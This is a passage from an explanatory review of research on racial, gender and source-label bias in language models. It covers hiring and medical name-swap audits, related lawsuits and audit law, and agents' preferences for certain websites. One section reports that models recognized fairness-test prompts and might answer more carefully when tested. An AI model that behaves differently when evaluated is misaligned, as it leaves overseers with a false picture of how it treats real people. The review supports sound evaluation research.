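The ratings slightly favored Black names in hiring and lending. The difference in hiring was 0.047 points on the five-point scale, with a 95 percent interval from 0.002 to 0.092, and in lending it was 0.045, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074. In triage it was practically zero. The lending result's p-value of roughly 0.002 would be convincing if it were the only test, but the smallest of 36 p-values has to be below about 0.0014 to pass the correction by itself. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that a small, consistent advantage would fit these data,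 but their equivalence tests rule out an advantage as large as Lukk's 0.090.

In hiring, the extra data described earlier ruled out a ranking disparity of more than 0.052 positions between Black and white names. This is a fairly strict test, since even the published disparity of 0.067 positions would move an applicant down one place in only about one ranking out of fifteen. But Lukk found that penalty for Asian applicants, so a test of Black and white names doesn't rule it out. In lending and triage, the detection floors were higher, and the tests could easily have missed a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's.

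Vohra and Ravikiran also reran Lukk's original aid requests on their five models. Both effects were in the same direction as Lukk's, with an Asian ranking penalty of 0.064 positions and a Black rating advantage of 0.193 points, but neither was statistically significant. Something about the aid requests may have produced Lukk's result, but this replication is too imprecise to establish that.

The order of the list affected the rankings about as much as any name did. The application listed first gained 0.11 positions on average, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two could be due to chance. An employer can cancel out the order effect by shuffling the list. An auditor who always lists the white name first would mistake the order effect for racial bias.

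### When the model recognizes the test

Vohra and Ravikiran tested rankings by showing five models one application four times, under a white, a Black, a Hispanic and an Asian name. All five models ranked the four applicants equal every time. These ties don't establish that the models are fair, because the models also gave a tie every time the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is the natural answer when the applications are otherwise identical.

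The models could also identify the purpose of the requests. In a new session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier request and asked what it was for. The models chose a test of fairness or bias every time when given a list of options, and gave that answer for 89 percent of the requests when asked to reply in their own words. A model that recognizes a fairness test might respond more carefully than it would to a real applicant, so equal treatment in such a test is weak evidence of equal treatment elsewhere.

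Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based all their ranking results on a disguised version. Each list contained four applications of different quality, and they rotated the names so that every race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. No single request looked like a comparison of races. When the models answered in their own words, they identified only 2 percent of these requests as fairness tests.

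The multiple-choice question gave a much higher figure, 70 percent. But the models also picked the fairness option for 74 percent of lists that contained no racial contrast, so offering that option probably prompted them to choose it. Neither question can show what influenced the original ranking.

Disguising the test may matter less when a model sees one applicant at a time, as in the audit by Gao and colleagues. None of the single applications in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit prompted a model to mention a fairness test in its own words. But realistic context about the job can still change the result. In a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, cited by Keita and colleagues, simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included such context. The models then favored Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, a much larger gap than Gao and colleagues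 found with their plain prompt.

### Why the two hiring audits disagree

Gao and colleagues report significant gaps in most of the models they tested, while Vohra and Ravikiran report none that remain significant after correction. The table compares the hiring parts of the two audits.

| | Gao and colleagues | Vohra and Ravikiran |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Fourteen, released from May 2023 to April 2026 | Five current models |
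| Applications | 24,024 matched pairs, for about 6,000 real postings | Twelve résumés, each under 40 names |
| Names | Distinctively Black and white names from two field experiments | Ten names for each of four racial groups, from a validated database |
| Question | Yes or no to a phone interview | Rating, yes-or-no decision and ranking |
| Analysis | Each model separately | Five models together, with 36 comparisons corrected as a group |
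| Gap in yes-or-no decisions | From 2.12 points for white names to 3.01 for Black names | 0.2 points for white names, with an interval from 0.5 for white to 0.2 for Black names |

The choice of models explains part of the difference, since Vohra and Ravikiran tested no model as old as GPT-3.5-turbo or as small as Llama-3.1-8B. But both audits tested Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues found it favored Black names by 1.04 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.73 to 1.32. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, its ratings leaned the same way by 0.03 standard deviations, but the interval just reached zero.

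The number and variety of applications probably matter more. In Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no test, the five models together made 600 hiring decisions about applicants with Black names and 600 about applicants with white names, so a gap of 0.2 points is about one decision. The detection floor of 0.47 points seems low enough to detect a gap like Qwen's, but it was that low only because changing the name hardly ever changed a decision. Most of the twelve résumés may have been clear acceptances or rejections, and a name can change the decision only when the case is close. Gao and colleagues' thousands of combinations must have included many more close cases, since between 2 and 15 percent of their models' answers changed.

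The names and prompts differed too. Gao and colleagues used names that earlier researchers had chosen for being distinctively Black or white, which may signal race more strongly. They also told the model to act as a hiring manager and gave it a job posting, while Vohra and Ravikiran's instructions mentioned only "an application under review." Neither audit varied the names or prompts in a way that would show how much they contributed.

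The two audits' results are more similar in effect size than in statistical significance. When about half of a model's answers are yes, their standard deviation is about 50 percentage points, so Qwen's gap of 1.04 points is about 0.02 standard deviations, and the largest gap, Llama's 3.01 points, is about 0.06. Vohra and Ravikiran's rating advantage for Black names in hiring was 0.04 standard deviations. Comparing ratings with yes-or-no answers is rough, but both audits are consistent with a very small advantage for Black names in recent models. Gao and colleagues had enough data to distinguish this advantage from zero for many individual models.

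Reasoning was mostly turned off in both audits. Reasoning is the text that some models write to work through a problem before they answer. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned it on for two models, the rating advantage for Black names in hiring fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. This was an exploratory check in one domain, but employers who leave reasoning on may see smaller gaps than those in either audit.

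### Salaries, summaries and pain

A model can favor a group in one task and disadvantage it in another. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1 to 3 percent. GPT-4o-mini, one of the five, gave them $899 more on average when acting as an ordinary recruiter. But in the audit by Gao and colleagues, it advanced women more often than men, by 1.85 points.

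However, Keita and colleagues also gave the male and female versions different titles, pronouns and descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. To separate these effects, they took 300 of the résumés and combined each name line (name, title and pronouns) with each set of descriptions, using four models. With the descriptions held fixed, the male name line raised the salary estimate in three of the four models. When the prompt instead described a senior recruiter with training in fairness, it did so in only one. Where the name line had a detectable effect, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

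Equal averages can also hide effects on individuals. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés under names from eight groups. The average tone was practically identical for every group. But changing the name altered the wording slightly more than rerunning the same résumé did, and the sentence assessing the applicant's fit for the job occasionally changed a lot. When another model made simulated hiring decisions from these summaries, the changes made its decisions less stable without consistently favoring any group. An audit that compares only group averages would miss these changes, though an applicant who lost an interview because of them would have reason to object.

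Clinicians tend to undertreat pain in Black and Hispanic patients, and models trained on their writing might do the same. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations, for example with reasoning on or off. The models rated patients' pain from 0 to 10 and made decisions about opioids. Each case appeared under eight identities, with race and sex either stated outright or suggested by a name. The researchers suspected that names would reveal bias that explicit labels would not, because developers train models to be careful about race when a prompt mentions it.

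They found no sign of this. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On the 50 cases written by clinicians, which provide most of the evidence, the results ruled out a gap of more than a quarter of a point for 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings. Six comparisons were significant under a weaker correction within a single configuration. All six favored Black patients and came from prompts that stated the patient's race.

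The evidence on opioids is less precise. The data could not rule out a difference of ten percentage points in 9 of the 238 comparisons about offering an opioid and 16 of the comparisons about giving a high dose. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the model configuration, the same white male patients received the high dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses.

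The information in the prompt and the choice of names can both distort such a test. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, and two of four models copied it every time. A copied rating can't change with the patient's identity, so the test could not have found bias in those models' ratings, and the researchers removed the patient's rating from the main study. Later, one small model, Gemma 3 12B, seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's when only names identified the patients. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. Patients with the other name, Todd Walsh, received almost the same ratings as everyone else. If Greg Baker had been the only white male name, the result would have looked like bias against white men.

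### What a name swap proves in law

American employment law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse because of a trait such as race, from disparate impact, which is using a seemingly neutral practice that excludes one group much more often than another without a good business reason. A name swap bears most directly on disparate treatment. If an application fails under one name and reliably succeeds under another, the name was a but-for cause. But a disparate-treatment claim normally also requires proof of intent, and a model's output doesn't show what the employer or the software company intended. The law protects applicants of every race, so a tool that favored Black names could expose an employer to liability just as one that favored white names could.

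The most prominent American case so far, *Mobley v. Workday*, relies on disparate impact. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants for many large employers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claim to continue, according to *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age-discrimination claim.

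On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, even from people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it properly. In July she refused Workday's request for an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law. The two sides were still gathering evidence (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). The court had not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

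Workday denies the claims and says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability." A name swap could test part of this statement, but even a convincing null result would not defeat the lawsuit. One plaintiff alleges that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as gaps in their work history. Both versions of a name-swapped application would have the same gap, so the software could reject both and appear fair. Removing the gap could test this claim, but to establish disparate impact, the plaintiffs would normally need to compare rejection rates among real applicants. The audits by Gao and colleagues and by Vohra and Ravikiran can't settle the matter either, because they tested general-purpose models with their own prompts, not Workday's product.

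The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, supported Mobley earlier in the lawsuit. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. Private disparate impact lawsuits such as Mobley's can continue.

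New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias, but it doesn't ask for name swaps. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), a tool must have had an audit within the past year. The auditor calculates the share of people the tool selects in each racial, ethnic and sex category and divides it by the share in the most selected category:

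impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

A state audit found that New York City did little to look for violations of Local Law 144 and did not adequately review employers' bias audits, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) advises companies to prepare for stricter enforcement.

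Even with perfect enforcement, the impact ratio could miss a gap that a name swap detects. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced about 90 percent of the Black names and 92 percent of the white ones, which gives a ratio of 0.98. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap of the fourteen models, and its ratio is about 0.93. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign, so neither model would raise concern.

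A tool can also have a low impact ratio even if changing an applicant's name never changes its decision. Suppose it ignores names but requires a university degree, and fewer of the Black applicants have one. If it therefore selects 60 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.70.

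## What does a name signal besides race and gender?

A name also suggests a person's social class, age and national origin. Names differ too in how common they are and how a model splits them into tokens. If a model's answer changes when Lakisha Washington replaces Emily Walsh, any of these differences could be responsible.

Social class is probably the best documented of the other things a name signals. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (2022), Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues asked 11,530 people in the United States to judge people's education, income or class from their names. Respondents ranked white and Asian names highest, Black names lower and Hispanic names lowest. In one survey that also stated each person's degree, respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with white names, although the gap was much smaller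 when the degree came from an Ivy League university. Listing the same degree on both résumés therefore may not make Emily and Lakisha seem equally well-off.

Johfre (2020) tested 228 American names and found that most also strongly signal age, and that people are much more likely to read older-sounding names as white than as Black. People's guesses matched actual birth years poorly, so a tester can't use birth records to correct for differences in perceived age. *Perceived Biological and Social Characteristics* reports ratings of 2,000 German first names, including whether each name sounds foreign and how familiar it is.

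Choosing a typical name from each group doesn't isolate race and gender, because names also signal other traits. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) reports ratings of perceived race for 1,000 American first names and ratings of 26 other traits for 336 of them. The trait ratings varied widely even among names that people associate with the same race and gender. Testers can use such ratings to choose names that differ in perceived race and little else, but this may weaken the racial signal. For example, Americans are less likely to read Jalen and Nia as Black than DaShawn and Tanisha, which are more common among the children of less educated Black mothers.

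Language models have learned some of these associations. The elite surnames in Abdullah X's test of Chilean surnames were often rare, so a model might have reacted to their rarity rather than their status. The study therefore included rare surnames with no particular class association. All eight models gave the elite surnames a higher probability of high status than the rare ones, so rarity alone does not explain the association.

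Adding a name to an application can change the score a model gives it. Qwen 3.7 Max scored applications with elite surnames 2.7 points lower than the same applications with no name. The penalty was 3.3 points for common surnames and 5.8 for rare ones, though the estimate for rare surnames is less precise.

### How a model splits a name

Models read text in units called tokens. A common name may be a single token, while a rarer one splits into several. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) studied how name swaps affect a retrieval system, which ranks documents by how well they match a query. Of the 60 first names in the study, 44 split into more than one token.

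The system, a modified version of ColBERTv2, represents each token as a list of numbers and compares the query with the document token by token:

score = the sum, over all query tokens, of the highest similarity to any document token.

Because the score is a sum, Kong could compare two documents' scores term by term to see which query tokens accounted for the difference. With the query "Who is an experienced doctor?", a profile scored 0.25 lower under the name Neha than under Jasmine. The term for "doctor" was slightly higher for Neha, and the term for "who" was lower.

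Kong ran 55,440 such swaps, combining 33 professions, 120 pairs of names and 14 profile templates. The terms for grammatical words such as "who" and "is" changed 1.44 times as much as those for content words such as "doctor." In a smaller test, Kong compared name swaps with other edits to see whether this pattern was specific to names.

| Edit | Example | Average change in score | Change in grammatical words relative to content words |
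|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Emily to Lakisha | 11.4% | 1.39 |
| Invented word | Emily to Zephyrox | 13.7% | 1.59 |
| Institution | Harvard to Stanford | 4.7% | 0.92 |
| Adjective | dedicated to committed | 3.4% | 1.17 |
| Number | "ten" to another number | 1.5% | 1.40 or 1.61, depending on the templates |

Changing a number also produced the pattern, so it was not specific to names. Name swaps moved the total score far more than most other edits. But replacing "Emily" with a meaningless string moved the score slightly more than replacing it with "Lakisha", so part of the effect of "Lakisha" could arise because it is an unfamiliar string of letters.

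But splitting names into more tokens doesn't seem to explain the differences between groups. Race and gender together accounted for 35 percent of the variation between names in the grammatical-word terms, compared with about 12 percent expected by chance. After Kong adjusted for the number of tokens, they still accounted for 33 percent. Spelling is harder to rule out, because short letter sequences predicted the effects of names left out of the analysis about as well as race and gender did, and spelling is correlated with social associations. The comparison with other edits used only five swaps of each kind, so its figures are rough.

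### Names, dialects and explicit labels

If a name simply told a model someone's race, other ways of conveying race should have the same effect. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million prompts. The prompts asked three models for medical, salary or legal advice that should not depend on the user's race or gender. The researchers signaled identity in four ways:

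- a first name in a note to the model ("User name is Tyrone")
- an explicit label in the same kind of note ("User is a Black male")
- a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English
- an earlier chatbot conversation with someone from the group.

For each question, they measured how far the signal moved the model's answer from the one it gave without the signal. They then calculated the correlation between the shifts that two signals caused across the same questions, where 1 means the shifts rise and fall together perfectly. Different lists of names for the same race had a correlation of about 0.99. Names and explicit labels had a correlation of 0.84, but dialect correlated with the other signals at only 0.49.

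The kind of signal mattered more than the race it signaled. Black and white versions of the same signal had a correlation of 0.98, while different signals of the same race averaged 0.66. These correlations don't measure average gaps, though. If a model told every Black user to ask for $1,000 less than a white user, the correlation would still be 1.

Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared average outcomes. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race the model favored. A tester who used only one signal would have reached a different conclusion from the majority of signals 32 percent of the time for race and 23 percent for gender. Results from names rarely differed from the majority and usually showed little or no gap. Results from dialect differed from the majority in six of the nine combinations for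 race.

One reason is that first names may be weak signals of race. When asked to classify users as Black, white or unknown, GPT-5.2 identified 9 to 36 percent of the users with Black names as Black, depending on the list of names. Llama-3.1 8B identified 5 to 11 percent. Both identified more than 99 percent of users with an explicit label. The hiring audits used first and last names together, which probably signal race more strongly.

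But a model's stated guess about a user doesn't always show what influences its output. The third model, OLMo2-7B, never classified a user as Black from dialect, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three. Its output may have depended on the wording itself or on an association that its guesses didn't reveal. The dialect version changes the whole question and uses simpler sentences. The researchers also compared it with standard English rather than a white dialect, so a dialect gap isolates race no better than a name gap does.

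### Changing gender and name separately

Testers can sometimes separate combined signals by changing them one at a time. In the main test of their emergency-room audit, Young and Matthews changed the patient's gender and first name together. For the two models that most clearly gave women less urgent ratings, they then ran each change separately. One follow-up changed "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male." Another, which serves as a baseline, changed Keisha to Aaliyah, a name associated with the same gender and race.

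In the table, a ratio above 1 means that flips put women at a disadvantage more often than men.

| Change | DeepSeek-V3.1 flip rate | DeepSeek-V3.1 ratio | Gemini-3-Flash flip rate | Gemini-3-Flash ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and name | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Name only | 9.9% | 1.02 | 18.5% | 0.82 |

For DeepSeek, the words for gender alone put women at a disadvantage, and a matching first name made the disadvantage larger. Even the gender-only swap may not isolate the effect of gender completely, because a man named Keisha is unusual and the mismatch itself could affect the model's output.

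Gemini's bias against women appeared only when gender and name changed together. Young and Matthews conclude that it comes from the combination, but the evidence is weak because they ran Gemini's follow-up tests through a different online service from the main test and compared the results with the original ratings. All the follow-up edits, including one that removed both name and gender, had flip rates of 18 to 19 percent. It would be odd for changing gender alone to flip more ratings than changing gender and name together, so the switch of service may have caused many of the flips. Random flips would also pull the ratio toward 1 and could hide a real bias. DeepSeek's results don't have this problem, because all its tests used the same service.

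### Can a tester change race alone?

Some scholars doubt that anyone can change race while keeping everything else the same. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a composite of many elements, including skin color, neighborhood, language and socioeconomic status (Wasow 2015, *Race as a ‘Bundle of Sticks’ featured on Vox*). On this view, a researcher can study the effect of one element, such as neighborhood, but should not treat it as the effect of race as a whole.

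Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the idea of a "treatment effect of race" because it assumes that two people could be identical except for their race, when racial categories are made up of social meanings and practices. Kohler-Hausmann also argues that discrimination is a thick ethical concept, meaning that the word both describes an act and judges it, as "cruel" does. To call a decision discriminatory, we therefore need an account of what the racial categories are and a moral theory of what is fair, and a causal comparison can't supply either. Courts have often reasoned differently. In one case that Phenomenal World (2019) discusses, the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same."

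Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, study perceived race because an experimenter can't change an applicant's race but can change what an employer believes about it. Greiner's *Timing Is Everything* places the start of the treatment at the moment the decision maker first perceives the trait. The applicant's work history comes before that moment, so it stays fixed. If the employer then assumes that the applicant is poor because of the perceived race, that assumption is part of the effect. For a model, the closest equivalent to this moment is when it processes the name.

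This approach works with names only if the name changes the belief about race and no other relevant belief, except through race. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call the general condition information equivalence. If B stands for a reader's beliefs about background features, such as the applicant's age, the condition is

B(Emily) = B(Lakisha).

Their main example is a survey that describes a country as "a democracy" or "not a democracy" and asks whether to attack it. People who read "a democracy" are also more likely to think the country is in Europe, which could affect their answer. When information equivalence fails, the measured effect need not be related to the effect of the belief under study.

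Testers can check the condition with a placebo test, here by asking how old or how well educated Emily and Lakisha seem. They can also state age and education in the résumé. In their surveys, Dafoe and colleagues found that stating details made beliefs more similar only for those details and closely related ones. Asking people to think about the scenario in the abstract didn't help. A failed placebo test doesn't always invalidate the experiment, because readers may not act on the extra belief. Crabtree and colleagues cite two earlier studies suggesting that people in name experiments did not respond to signals of class.

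To see where the two sides disagree, suppose a model recommends Emily for an interview 60 percent of the time and Lakisha 56 percent. The tester then adds a white name that people associate with a lower class and a Black name that they associate with a higher class. The four names differ only in the race and class they signal.

| | Higher-class name | Lower-class name |
|---|---|---|
| White name | 60% (Emily) | 57% |
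| Black name | 59% | 56% (Lakisha) |

Changing race at the same level of class lowers the rate by one point, and changing class within the same race lowers it by three. Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, perceived race has an effect of at least one point. The effect could be four points if the model associates the name Lakisha with a lower class only because it associates the name with being Black. If the class signal comes from the name itself, the other three points are not an effect of perceived race. We can't tell from the table which is the case, so the effect may be well defined but still hard to measure.

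Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, object that perceiving someone's race and perceiving their other relevant features each partly constitute the other, so they are not separate events. If so, matching the names on class removes part of what it means for someone to be seen as Black. The one-point gap would then understate the role of race, and a gap of zero would not show that race has no effect on the model's output.

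This dispute doesn't change the four-point gap between Emily and Lakisha. If class has nothing to do with the job, the employer has a problem whether the gap reflects race or class. But the distinction can matter in court, because federal employment law forbids discrimination by race but not by class.

### From an effect of names to an effect of race

With enough repeated runs and a suitable baseline edit, a name swap supports the claim that the model treated Lakisha Washington worse than Emily Walsh on the same résumé. This matters even if the cause is unclear, since a real applicant named Lakisha Washington could lose an interview because of it.

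A claim about Black names in general requires testing many names. To attribute the gap to perceived race, a tester also has to assume that the model associates the names with race and that the names' other differences balance out across the groups or do not affect the output. Name ratings can help check for differences in class and age, and swaps between equally rare names of the same race can help check for effects of rarity and tokens. None of these checks covers every difference, so Morla and colleagues attribute any gap in their audit to everything a name conveys, not to race alone.

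The same assumptions apply to gender, but testers often have another check because prompts can state gender directly. DeepSeek gave women less urgent ratings when only the words for gender changed, so quirks of the first names can't explain the whole gap.

To claim that a model treats Black people worse in general, researchers would need similar results from other signals, such as dialect or an explicit label. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each signal and the range across signals, because an average could hide gaps in opposite directions.

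## Does the same text fare differently when its stated source changes?

Often it does, but the size of the change varies widely. Naming a famous author may raise a model's rating of a research paper by a fraction of a point, while changing the retailer's web address can determine which product a shopping agent picks.

To measure this, a tester changes only the text's source label, such as the author, the news outlet or the website. This avoids one difficulty of swapping names in job applications, because the same article could have appeared in another newspaper. But like an applicant's name, a source label signals several things at once. "CNN" suggests a country, a political leaning and a large audience as well as a standard of reporting.

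### Who said it?

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral each write 50 statements on each of 24 topics, including pandemic lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. All four models then rated how far they agreed with each of the 4,800 statements under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to a person of unspecified nationality, to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name.

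With no source given, average agreement was above 90 percent for every pairing of writer and rater, though it was lower on some topics. For example, DeepSeek's average agreement with Grok's statements about Taiwan was 56 percent. When the prompt attributed the statements to a person from China, all four models agreed less. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, at 6.2 percentage points across all topics. On politics and international relations, its agreement fell by 24.4 points and Grok's by 14.2. The drops for Mistral and o3-mini were 4.5 and 2.6 points, and Mistral's was not statistically significant. Across the whole dataset, agreement was also lower for the Chinese label than for the French and American ones, so merely mentioning a nationality doesn't explain the result.

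Whether the stated source raised or lowered agreement depended on the topic. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people. Grok rated its agreement with one statement in favor of universal public healthcare at 95 percent when it was attributed to "a person" and at zero when it was attributed to "a person from the USA."

Germani and Spitale suggest that the models judge a statement partly by whether it fits the views they associate with its source. In one case, DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85 percent to zero when the stated author was changed to a Chinese person. Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The healthcare example also fits this account. But these are selected examples, and a model's explanation of its rating may not describe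 what caused it.

Labeling the source as human or machine had much less effect. Attributing a statement to a language model raised or lowered average agreement by less than one point.

### Outlets, journals and shops

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models choose between items with the same meaning but different source labels. The labels were news outlets, research journals and conferences, or online shops, depending on the task. The preferences were often strong, especially in larger models, and depended on the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96 percent of its comparisons when the papers were about health and 19 percent when they were about computer vision. Best Buy won 97 percent for electronics and 51 percent for groceries.

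These percentages can overstate a label's influence. When two texts have the same meaning, the model has little else to base its choice on, so even a slight preference can decide nearly every comparison. The model also has to choose one of them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed this requirement in a test with conflicting information by adding the answer "Can't be answered." Most of their 13 models still chose between the sources in the majority of cases, and 11 ranked the types of source in the same order as before.

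Khan and colleagues also used real articles, which differ in content. For each of 3,855 news events, a model chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles. Most of the larger models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when they could see the names. After a swap, the choices shifted with the labels, so models chose a right-leaning article more often when it carried a left-leaning outlet's name. An auditor who only counted which articles a model picked would have mistaken part of the labels' effect for a preference about the articles' politics.

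It seems easier to get a model to use a particular criterion than to stop using one. Telling the models not to favor any outlet made little difference, and sometimes it strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. But when the researchers asked GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritize price in choosing among Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest one 70 percent of the time, up from 48.4 percent.

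### Search agents and the less suitable item

In a real search, an agent may pick Booking.com more often than Expedia because Booking.com offers better hotels or appears higher in the list. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tried to rule out both explanations. They gave twelve models 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or academic papers, and each model searched the web and selected from up to ten results.

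Another language model, which could not see the sources, recorded which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then paired results from different websites that met exactly the same requirements. They ran each list repeatedly, rotating it so that every result appeared once in every position. They could then compare the two results in a pair at the same position, such as third.

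A website's raw success rate would still depend on which rivals it happened to face. Song and colleagues therefore used a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates ratings from paired contests much as chess ratings do. From a website's rating β they calculated a preference score,

τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν e^(β/2)),

where an average website has a rating of zero and ν captures how often a comparison ends in a tie. A score of 0.10 means that the agent should select the website's items 10 percentage points more often than those of an average website.

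All twelve models favored Walmart, but only two favored Target. Ten favored Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia. Among the four most common websites in each domain, 110 of the 144 combinations of model and website showed a significant preference. The median score was +15 points for favored websites and −18 for disfavored ones.

Song and colleagues next paired items that met the same requirements except for one, and looked at comparisons in which the agent selected only one item. The agent selected the less suitable item in a median of 68 percent of cases when that item came from a favored website and the better one came from a disfavored website. The median was 2 percent with the websites reversed, and 19 percent when the agent had no clear preference between the websites.

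This contrast alone doesn't show that the label made the difference. Walmart's listings might have clearer descriptions or another advantage that the list of requirements left out. Song and colleagues used the same runs to decide which websites were favored, so such an advantage could both cause a website to be classified as favored and help its less suitable items win.

They therefore hid the web addresses and website names in the same search results, then restored them. Restoring them raised the scores of favored websites by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of disfavored websites by 5.9. In most models, the web address alone accounted for over 80 percent of the increase in the gap between the two groups. Any preference that remained when the addresses and names were hidden must have come from the items themselves or from clues the masking missed.

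Song and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took pairs of equally suitable items, one from a favored website and one from a disfavored website, and showed agents each pair with the original labels and with the labels swapped, in both orders. The table shows the percentage-point difference between how often agents chose an item under the favored label and under the disfavored one.

| Domain | Smallest effect | Median of twelve models | Largest effect |
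|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 19.2 (GPT-5.4-nano) | 40.0 | 64.7 (Llama-4-Maverick) |
| Accommodation | 2.5 (Llama-4-Scout) | 11.5 | 24.1 (GPT-5.4-nano) |
| Academic papers | 8.8 (Qwen2.5-32B) | 13.8 | 21.4 (Llama-4-Maverick) |

The favored label helped in all 36 combinations of model and domain, and 33 of the effects were statistically significant. GPT-5.4-nano had the smallest effect in shopping and the largest in accommodation.

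Training can create such a preference unintentionally. Song and colleagues invented pairs of retailers and trained three models to choose whichever of two products better met a request. When one retailer's name appeared on the better product in 80 percent of the training examples, the models later chose that retailer 70 to 75 percent of the time between equally suitable products. They showed almost no preference when its name appeared on the better product half the time.

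### Famous authors and unknown universities

An author's reputation can strongly affect how human reviewers judge a research paper. In a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues, reviewers assessed a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known young researcher. Rejection was recommended by 65.4 percent of reviewers when only the young researcher was named, 48.2 percent when no author was named, and 22.6 percent when the laureate was named. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) describes this experiment and reports a new one that tested four models on 330 economics papers. Three of the four rated the same paper higher under the name of a top male economist or an elite institution than with no author listed.

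Newer models show the effect too. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had five models rate 600 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the author described either as "a less established researcher" or as a well-known one with over 100,000 citations. All the models except GPT-5.6 Sol rated submissions 0.2 to 0.6 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the author was well known. The average gap is uncertain because the study reports both 0.32 and 0.18 points for what appears to be the same setup.

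University names have smaller effects. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini about ten published papers. They attributed each paper to someone at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities nearby. When the model acted as a journal editor, the less prestigious affiliation lowered the paper's quality score by about 1 percent. When it acted as a reviewer, the same change made it recommend rejection half a percentage point more often.

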